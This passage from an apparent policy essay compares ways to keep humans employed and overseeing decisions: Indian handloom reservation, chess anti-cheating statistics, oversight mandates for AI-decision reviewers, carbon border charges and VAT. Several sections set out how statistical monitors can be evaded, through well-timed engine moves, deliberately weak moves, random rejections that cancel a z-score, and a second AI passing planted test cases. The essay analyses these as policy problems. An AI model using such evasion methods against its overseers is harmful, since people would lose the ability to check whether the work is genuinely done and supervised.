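We can't tell from these numbers how many weavers the ban has kept in work, because the decline might have been faster or much the same without it. Comparing reserved and unreserved kinds of cloth would be more informative than the totals, because both face the same changes in fashion, wages and credit.

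### Power-loom cloth sold as handmade

Power-loom owners can cheat by weaving reserved articles, which breaks the 1985 law. Shops can also sell power-loom cloth as handmade, which deceives customers even if the article isn't on the list. The Hans India's *Handloom Act violators go scot-free* reports that shops more than double their profit margin this way, and that cloth sold as handloom in shopping malls most likely comes from power looms. The newspaper cites no survey to support this, but shops have a clear incentive to mislabel cloth.

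Inspectors visit many power looms and find very few violations.

| Period | Power looms inspected | Police cases | Looms inspected per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005–06 | 193,615 | 33 | About 5,900 |
| Almost four years to February 2022 | 1,114,667 | 218 | About 5,100 |

The first row comes from an answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, and the second from the Lokmat Times. The Hans India obtained state records showing only 28 cases in Telangana between 2004–05 and 2019–20, fewer than two a year.

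A low rate could mean that power-loom owners obey the law, or that inspections miss violations. The government sets its agencies a target for the number of looms they inspect, which they beat by about 1% in 2005–06. An agency can meet such a target by visiting the most convenient workshops, whether or not it finds anything. An inspector can see at once whether a loom has a motor and what it is weaving, but the owner can switch to a reserved article the next day.

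There were 33 cases in 2005–06 and only 10 convictions. The maximum penalty was six months in prison, a fine of 5,000 rupees per loom, or both. If each conviction involved one loom and the full fine, the expected fine was about a quarter of a rupee per loom inspected. If hand weaving adds 600 rupees to the cost of a sari, an owner who wove nine reserved saris on a power loom would save more than the maximum fine, even if conviction were certain. The risk of prison might deter some owners, but the fine alone fails the evasion condition by a wide margin. A 2026 law amended the Act with effect from June 16, according to a Ministry of Textiles notification (2026), so these figures don't show how well the amended Act works.

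### Ending protection for small firms

India also reserved some products for small firms, whatever machines they used, and later abolished the policy. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) measured the effects of abolishing it.

India's policy of reserving products for small firms began in 1967 with 47 products and covered more than 1,000 by 1996. An expert committee described the choice of products as arbitrary. For most of the period studied, a firm counted as small if its plant and machinery had cost no more than 10 million rupees. A larger firm that already made a reserved product could continue, but it couldn't expand unless it exported most of its output. A small firm that invested past the limit had to stop making the product. The policy helped small firms survive but penalized them for growing. The handloom law doesn't have this defect, because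 it doesn't limit how many handlooms a firm can have.

The government removed products from the list in stages, mostly between 2002 and 2008, and removed the last ones in 2015. Martin and colleagues used the staggered timing to compare factories before and after their product lost its protection. Their data cover roughly 30,000 factories a year from 2000 to 2007, about a quarter of which made a reserved product at the start.

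| After a product lost protection | Factories that already made it | Factories that started making it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | −2% | +8% |
| Output | No significant change | +26% |
| Average wage | No significant change | +7% |

Among existing producers, those that the investment limit had held back grew, while the smaller ones shrank. Overall, jobs increased. A district with the average loss of protection, 7.6% of employment, gained about 6% in factory employment. Martin and colleagues found no significant link between the loss of protection and jobs in informal workshops, so the new factory jobs don't seem to have come at the expense of informal workers. They also found no sign that the affected factories had been following different trends before they lost protection.

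Decades of protection had not made the smallest firms able to compete without it. A similar policy for firms with human decision-makers might have to be permanent unless customers came to prefer those firms. The reform's good results for jobs are less likely to be repeated. The factories that entered after the reform were often more productive, but they still hired people. If the entrants had been firms that let AI do most of the work, the same shift in production could have reduced employment.

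### Chess after engines overtook people

Chess programs, or *engines*, have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades. Stockfish, one of the strongest, is free, so anyone who only wanted to see the best chess could watch two engines play each other. Professional players still compete for prizes because spectators and sponsors care about the people playing.

The ban covers only the game itself. Professionals use engines to prepare openings and study their mistakes, and broadcasters show viewers an engine's assessment of each position. Chess therefore combines heavy use of AI with decisions that people have to make alone.

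Engine help during a game is hard to prove because the only evidence may be the good moves themselves. The usual statistical test compares a player's moves with an engine's first choices, but agreement alone proves little because in some positions the best move is obvious to almost everyone. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a system by Kenneth Regan that accounts for this, as Turk and Polson (2026) explain in *Chess Signatures of Play*.

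For each position, Regan's model estimates the probability *r* that an honest player of a given skill would choose the engine's favorite move. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of matches. The test then measures how far the actual number exceeds it, in standard deviations:

*z* = (actual matches − sum of *r*) / √(sum of *r*(1 − *r*))

Suppose a player's ten games at a tournament include 300 positions worth analyzing. A player of this strength would find the engine's move 60% of the time in 200 of them, and 30% of the time in the other 100, which are harder.

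| Positions | Number | *r* | Expected matches | Sum of *r*(1 − *r*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 48 |
| Harder | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 21 |
| Total | 300 | | 150 | 69 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 69, or 8.3. If the player matches the engine 186 times, *z* is 36 / 8.3, or 4.3. Officials typically treat a score of about 4 as grounds for suspicion.

The threshold is this high because officials test so many people. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 2 would flag about one in 44 honest players, while a threshold of 4 flags about one in 30,000. The calculation also depends on knowing a player's true strength, so a child who has improved faster than their official rating could get a high score without any help.

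### The value of a single move

The high threshold makes it much easier to cheat occasionally without being caught. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had two copies of Stockfish play each other at the level of a human club player. In some games, a full-strength engine could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. The table shows White's average score over a million games for each method, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

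| Help per game | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move at a well-chosen moment | 0.705 |
| Two moves at well-chosen moments | 0.822 |

One well-chosen move helped White far more than five random ones. By the standard rating formula, it improved White's results as much as about 140 extra rating points would. The helper intervened only when the gain from its move was at least comparable to the expected gain from waiting for a better moment. Keren hasn't yet tested this with people, and one move might help less in games between grandmasters, who make fewer serious mistakes.

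Suppose the tournament player in the earlier example takes one engine move in each of ten games, always in a hard position. The player would have found about three of those ten moves anyway, so the help adds seven matches on average and raises *z* by 0.84. The expected *z* grows with the square root of the number of games, so it would take about 225 games to reach 4. To reach 4 in ten games, the player would need about 47 engine moves.

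A careful cheat can avoid even this small increase by playing second-best moves when little is at stake. Turk and Polson point out that Regan's score depends only on totals, so good moves in hard positions and weak ones in easy positions can cancel out. They propose also looking at the order of events, because an honest player tends to play worse when a position becomes complicated, while someone who consults an engine may play unusually well right after the change.

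Their test keeps a running score that rises after a suspicious game and falls after an ordinary one. An honest player's score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many games officials check, so they can monitor a player continuously. In simulated matches of up to 60 games, the test caught 98% of blatant cheats (typically after 14 games), 46% of moderate ones and almost none of the subtle ones. The simulated cheats behaved exactly as the test assumes, so real ones would probably be harder to catch.

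### The same test for reviewers of AI decisions

A regulator could use Regan's formula to look for reviewers who approve whatever an AI proposes. Suppose independent doctors re-examine a sample of an insurer's files and find that a careful reviewer would agree with the AI on 95% of them. A reviewer who approves the AI's proposals on 1,000 files in a row has then agreed with it 50 more times than expected. The table shows how the test weakens as the AI improves.

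| How often a careful reviewer agrees with the AI | *z* after 1,000 approvals in a row | Files needed to reach a *z* of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 7.3 | About 300 |
| 99% | 3.2 | About 1,600 |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | About 16,000 |

A large insurer would produce enough files even in the last row. The regulator would find it harder to estimate the rate of careful agreement precisely, and an error of a fraction of a percentage point could make an honest reviewer look guilty. Chess officials can draw on millions of past games to make such an estimate, but there is no comparable public record of insurers' files.

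Reviewers could also use the chess cheat's trick. If careful reviewers agree with the AI 95% of the time, someone who rejects 5% of its proposals at random gets a *z* of about zero without opening a file. Test cases with planted errors would still expose this reviewer, who would miss about 95% of them.

### Supervised and online games

A player at home can easily hide the use of an engine by running it in another window or on a phone. Keren reports that Chess.com, the largest platform, closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, including those of a few grandmasters. The site has about 200 million members, so it closes about one account in 2,000 each month. The rate among active players is probably higher, because many accounts are inactive. Someone who loses an account under an invented name may be able to open another.

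In a tournament hall, a cheat needs a hidden device or an accomplice. Arbiters watch the players, and organizers can search for phones or delay the broadcast of moves so that an accomplice outside sees them too late. The penalties are also heavier. FIDE banned the grandmaster Igor Rausis for six years after a photograph showed him using a phone in a toilet during a 2019 tournament. Professionals play under their real names, so they can't start again under new ones after being caught.

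We can't infer how much more common cheating is online from the number of closed accounts, since far more people play there and the platform examines them differently. But supervision clearly makes cheating harder and more likely to be detected, without relying on statistics that may take hundreds of games to become conclusive.

Supervision is affordable in chess partly because one arbiter can watch many boards, and a player may make only 40 moves in several hours. A claims department makes thousands of decisions a day. Watching its reviewers as closely as an arbiter watches a final might cost as much as employing them, so this kind of supervision makes sense only for a few important decisions.

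### Who pays for the human

The handloom programs have a small direct public cost, but if the ban works, buyers of reserved articles pay more than they would for power-loom cloth, and power-loom workers lose jobs they could have had. Weavers also bear part of the cost, because the ban keeps open a job that pays most households less than 5,000 rupees a month. Chess gets its money from spectators, sponsors, subscribers and players who pay entry fees. They all pay voluntarily, and no law has removed the alternative to human chess.

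Financial incentives also affect enforcement. A chess platform loses customers if they think everyone is cheating, so it has a commercial reason to pay for detection, although exposing a popular player may be embarrassing. An agency that inspects power looms earns nothing extra by finding a violation, and a shop that sells fake handloom cloth profits as long as its customers don't find out.

Chess.com passed 100 million members at the end of 2022 and has since doubled its membership. More people playing doesn't necessarily mean more paid work, and only a small number of players can live on prize money. The official number of Indian handloom workers fell by 46% from 1995–96 to 2019–20. The ban may have slowed that decline, but it didn't reverse it.

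Some customers pay a premium for human-made cloth, so handloom weavers don't depend entirely on legal protection. A bride may want a handwoven silk sari because she values the weaver's skill. India exported about 13.3 billion rupees' worth of handloom products in 2025–26. For such cloth, a trusted label may help weavers more than a ban on power looms. The ban matters more for ordinary towels and bedsheets, because few buyers would pay extra for handwoven ones and weavers have little other protection.

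Most business decisions are like the towel. A company that orders a credit check, a delivery route or a stock forecast doesn't watch someone produce it, and would accept a better one from a machine. A law could reserve such decisions for people, but every firm would have a reason to evade it, and that reason would grow stronger as AI improved. Stronger chess engines also make cheating more tempting, but spectators remain interested in human players.

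Some people do care who makes a business decision. A patient denied coverage for an operation, or an applicant rejected for a job, may want to know that a person looked at the case. Chess fans who suspect that the players are using engines can stop watching, and the organizers lose money. But the patient may have insurance that an employer chose, and the applicant has no business to withdraw because they aren't the company's customer.

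## Rules that stop at a border

An Indian inspector can visit a power loom in Tamil Nadu but not one in Bangladesh. As Kulveit and colleagues warned, the mandates and taxes in the earlier cases have the same limit. They bind every firm, but only within one jurisdiction. *Leakage* is the movement of a regulated activity to places or firms the rule does not reach. A company can move its work abroad, or stay and lose customers to foreign rivals that are not subject to the rule.

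### How a domestic mandate can backfire

Suppose an industry has 100 firms of equal size, all selling to the same customers worldwide. Fifty are in a country that is considering a mandate for human oversight. Of these, 45 already have genuine oversight and 5 delegate to AI. The 50 firms abroad all delegate. As in the earlier replicator example, the ratio of delegating to overseeing firms rises by 20% a year.

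The mandate makes the 5 domestic delegators bring people back, so the worldwide share of firms with oversight rises at once from 45% to 50%. After that, the share depends on whether the mandate also raises costs for the other 45 firms, which may have to keep logs, pay auditors and prepare for inspections even if they were already doing everything the law requires. The last column assumes that these costs raise the yearly change in the ratio from 20% to 30%.

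| Year | No mandate | Mandate without extra costs | Mandate with extra costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% | 21% |
| 10 | 12% | 14% | 7% |

The mandate helps slightly without the extra costs, but it only delays the decline. When those costs are included, the world has less oversight from the third year onward than it would with no mandate.

Relocation can do the same damage faster. If the 5 delegators move abroad, the mandate achieves nothing. If the paperwork also drives out some of the other 45, and they then drop oversight, the worldwide share immediately falls below 45%.

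The example assumes that customers can buy from anywhere. The insurance mandates are harder to avoid, because California's rule applies to the patient's claim wherever the reviewer works, and an insurer needs a license to sell in the state. Rules covering software, design or data analysis would be much easier to avoid.

### Charging imports for carbon

The European Union has had this problem with carbon dioxide since 2005, when it began requiring factories and power plants to hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. In December 2025 an allowance cost about €83. Industry in 49 countries outside the EU paid an average carbon price of €2.84, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). For years the EU protected factories exposed to foreign competition by giving them many of their allowances free.

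The *carbon border adjustment mechanism* (CBAM) is gradually replacing those free allowances. It covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The importer declares how much carbon dioxide the producer emitted in making the goods and buys a certificate for each tonne, at a price that follows the EU's own carbon price. The EU deducts any carbon price already paid abroad and reduces the bill to reflect the allowances that EU factories still get free.

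Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the carbon price is €80 a tonne, and an EU steelworks used to get 1.4 free allowances per tonne of steel. In 2026 it loses 2.5% of these and keeps 1.365, so it pays for the other 0.635 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about €51. A firm importing a tonne of the same steel pays the same. By 2034 the free allowances are gone and both pay €160. If the foreign producer has by then paid a tax of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer deducts €20 and pays €140.

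The charge has applied to imports since January 2026, but no importer has paid it yet. Certificate sales begin on February 1, 2027, according to CM Trade Law's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), and importers have until September 30, 2027 to hand in certificates for their 2026 imports. The rules exempt anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes a year, a group that includes about 90% of importers but accounts for only 1% of the emissions.

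On December 1, 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed that, from 2028, the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism would also cover 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this would raise the yearly value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion. The governments and Parliament still have to formally adopt the deal.

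### Measured leakage and forecasts

The best evidence that foreign rivals gained sales comes from French customs data. In *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025) compared French manufacturers' imports of materials covered by the EU's carbon price, such as steel and glass, with their imports of other materials, before and after the price took effect. For the average manufacturer, the share of covered imports that came from outside the EU rose from 29.7% in 2004 to 34% in 2019, relative to the trend for other materials. The shift became significant only from 2013, as the policy grew stricter.

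An earlier study that Coster and colleagues cite found no significant leakage between 2004 and 2011, which fits this timing. Another found that French factories subject to the carbon price did not change their imports. This is also compatible with leakage, because the companies that switched suppliers were often the factories' customers, which don't need allowances themselves.

There is less evidence that companies moved out. *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?* (Koch and Basse Mama, 2019) found that the system's average effect on German multinationals' investment abroad was close to zero, though with a wide margin of error. A steelworks is expensive to move, but its customers can change suppliers with their next order. A firm that sells AI decisions may be able to move almost as easily as its customers can switch.

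Estimates of how much of a rule's effect is lost to leakage vary widely. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, an OECD working paper, estimates that leakage offsets about 13% of the emissions that cement and steel plants cut at home, though it calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Schroeder and Stracca found that carbon taxes reduced emissions within a country but not the emissions caused by what its people consume, including imports. Taken literally, this means leakage cancelled the whole benefit, mostly in countries that trade a lot. The two studies cover different industries and policies, so the true figure for a given rule could lie anywhere between them.

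None of these figures measures CBAM's effect on leakage, since importers haven't yet paid. The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) quotes a study of Indian steel exporters that comes closest to an early measurement. While importers only had to report emissions, the cleaner exporters raised their prices by 2–3% without losing sales, and the dirtiest exporters' prices fell by about 9%, apparently because buyers were preparing for the charge.

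The claim that a border charge stops leakage therefore rests on models. Coster and colleagues simulated a carbon price of €100 per tonne. It cut emissions from making French manufacturers' materials by 0.42% without a border charge and by 3.07% with one. The cut was larger with the charge because firms bought less from Russia and China and more at home. Prices of manufactured goods rose by 1.42% with the charge, compared with 0.87% without it. The model holds French spending constant and leaves out how other countries respond, so it can't forecast global emissions.

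Even a perfect border charge protects firms only in their home market. A European steelworks that sells to Brazil still pays for its carbon emissions and gets no rebate at the border, while its rivals there may pay nothing.

### Clean steel for Europe

A foreign producer can lower its bill without cutting emissions by sending its cleanest output to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere, which critics call *resource shuffling*. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, published by the climate think tank Sandbag, estimates what this could save China. Once the charge is fully in force, the yearly fees would be €1.385 billion if China's exports had average emissions, but €303 million if it reserved its lowest-carbon products for Europe. In the second case, Chinese exporters would gain a net €147 million, because the carbon price also raises what European customers pay. This is a scenario rather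 than an observed response, but it would be easy to carry out because the covered exports amount to only 0.8% of China's flat steel production.

Shuffling is legal. It is also legal to alter a product slightly abroad so that it no longer counts as basic steel, which is one reason for adding the 417 products. Under the scrap loophole, leftover metal from foreign factories counts as having no emissions, so a producer can melt it down and declare a low figure even though making the metal emitted carbon.

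Importers can also lie outright. One plant may make several grades of cement with very different emissions under the same customs code, so an importer can bring in a dirty grade and declare a clean one. The Commission also concedes that it can't currently confirm which plant a shipment came from. The December deal gives it more power to trace goods and act against abuse. But even for carbon, which verifiers can measure at the plant, it is hard to tie the measurement to a particular shipment.

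### Value-added tax on foreign digital services

AI services don't pass through customs, so the closer precedent is value-added tax (VAT) on apps, streaming and other digital services. Since 2003, companies outside the EU that sell such services to consumers in the EU have had to charge VAT at the rate of the customer's country. An American company that sells a €10 subscription to someone in Germany adds 19%, or €1.90, just as a German company would, so neither can reduce the tax by moving.

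The seller doesn't need an office in Europe. It registers online with the tax authority of one EU country and files a single quarterly return that lists its sales in each country. That authority passes the tax on to those countries. To show where a customer is, the seller generally needs two pieces of evidence that agree, such as a billing address and the location of the customer's bank. App stores usually have to collect the tax for the developers who sell through them, so a few large companies handle it for thousands of small ones.

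The EU's one-stop system for digital services collected more than €3 billion in 2015, including tax from sellers based in the EU. Nobody knows exactly how much foreign sellers evade, because tax authorities have no list of companies that never registered. Governments can go after well-known sellers through their brands, bank accounts and often offices in Europe, but a small seller with none of these can often ignore the rules. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors concluded that many problems with collecting VAT on online sales remained unsolved.

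For sales between businesses, the customer usually reports the purchase and owes the tax itself. This is the most useful feature for a rule on delegation, because a government can collect from the customer even if the foreign seller is out of reach. Suppose a German retailer pays a foreign company €1 million a year to screen job applicants. The retailer already has to report that purchase for VAT, though it can normally reclaim the tax. The government could use the same return to collect a non-reclaimable charge on unsupervised AI decisions.

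### What an invoice leaves out

A VAT inspector needs the price and the customer's country, which are both on the invoice. But an invoice for screening job applications doesn't show whether a person read them. The results may not show it either, since a rejection that a recruiter considered for ten minutes can look identical to one that an AI produced in a second. A token tax avoids this problem only because it taxes all AI use alike, whether or not a person supervises it.

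A government could copy CBAM's *default values*, the emissions it assumes when an importer has no verified data. For some Indian hot-rolled steel, these defaults lead to a charge of up to €293 per tonne in 2026, according to BloombergNEF's *EU Carbon Border Tariff Is Reshaping Industrial Trade Flows*. The law could treat every decision bought from abroad as unsupervised unless the supplier proves otherwise. If the charge were €3 per decision and genuine oversight cost €2, an honest supplier would have a reason to provide both the oversight and the proof. But a supplier that could fake the proof for 10 cents would save even more, and the default wouldn't make real oversight any easier to recognize.

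Shuffling would also be simple. Suppose a foreign company decides 10 million cases a year, 200,000 of them for European clients, and has enough careful reviewers for 3% of its work. It could have them review every European case and pass an honest audit without hiring anyone. Shuffling would defeat the whole purpose of a carbon rule, since a tonne does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but only half the purpose of an oversight rule. European applicants would get a real human decision, but the company would still run almost entirely on unsupervised AI and grow as a result.

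Border rules are hardest to apply when the import is an ordinary good rather than an AI service. A foreign shirt manufacturer might let AI choose its suppliers, set its prices and schedule its workers. A domestic rival that must have people make those decisions would lose sales to it, and customs officers could not tell from the shirts how the foreign firm was managed. The EU can pick out 417 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, but a similar list for AI management would have to include almost every product, because almost all of them depend on management decisions.

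A country could instead protect its exporters by applying the mandate only to work for domestic customers, much as VAT exempts exports. Its firms could then compete abroad on equal terms, but only because they could delegate all their work for foreign customers to AI.

### Certifying foreign suppliers

Certification would let foreign companies sell without paying the default charge if an approved auditor confirmed that their reviewers really make the decisions. The best argument for it is that suppliers will change their practices to get access to a large market. Many foreign factories had never had to give their customers the actual figures used in the EU's carbon reports. When the EU stopped generally accepting default values in mid-2024, the share of imports reported with actual figures rose from about 10% to 46% within a quarter. It later reached 95% among importers of more than 50 tonnes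 a year.

Those reports had not yet been properly verified, however, and verification is the weakest part of certifying oversight. An auditor on a site visit can check the reviewers' training and watch them work for a day, but the reviewers could approve everything unread the next morning. In most such schemes, the supplier also chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who fails clients tends to lose them. The planted test cases described earlier are more promising because the domestic buyer can send them without needing permission to enter the supplier's country, although a second AI could still pass them.

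Certification also has a fixed cost, which favors large suppliers. Neder calculates that an exporter selling less than 550 tonnes of flat steel a year to the EU in 2026 may do better to accept the default charge than to document its real emissions. A small foreign firm with careful reviewers could face the same choice.

### Agreements among large markets

If a few large economies adopted the same rule, firms would gain less by leaving any one of them. Suppose these economies buy 80% of an industry's output and apply the rule to everything they buy, wherever it comes from. Delegating firms could then compete openly for only the other 20%. Unlike the voluntary pacts discussed earlier, this agreement would restrain newcomers, because they need customers in the member economies.

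It could also grow, because a country that taxes carbon keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU at the border. In November 2026 the Commission set out how importers can deduct carbon prices paid abroad, including those paid under Turkey's new trading system (Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Norway and Iceland will apply the border charge themselves from January 2027. The Commission credits CBAM with encouraging carbon pricing elsewhere, although many of the world's 80 or so carbon pricing schemes predate it.

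The main argument against such an agreement is that each government would have to trust the others' inspectors. A member that signed the rule but enforced it weakly would give its own firms the savings from delegation while keeping their access to customers in the other member countries. With a carbon tax, other governments can at least look up the rate and check who paid, but a law on oversight can be strict on paper while inspectors rarely find a violation, as with India's power looms. Airline crew rules are similar in most countries partly because inspectors can count the pilots wherever an aircraft lands.

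Countries left out would object as well. India and South Africa have repeatedly criticized the EU for unilaterally imposing its carbon price on others, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). A rule on oversight would give them a stronger case, because it would penalize a supplier for something the importing country can't measure.

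An agreement would probably work best in banking, insurance and medicine, where foreign firms generally already need a local license. The licensing regulator could demand the reviewers' payroll records, send in test cases and withdraw the license from a firm that fails them. Makers of shirts and software need no license, so they could go on delegating to AI.
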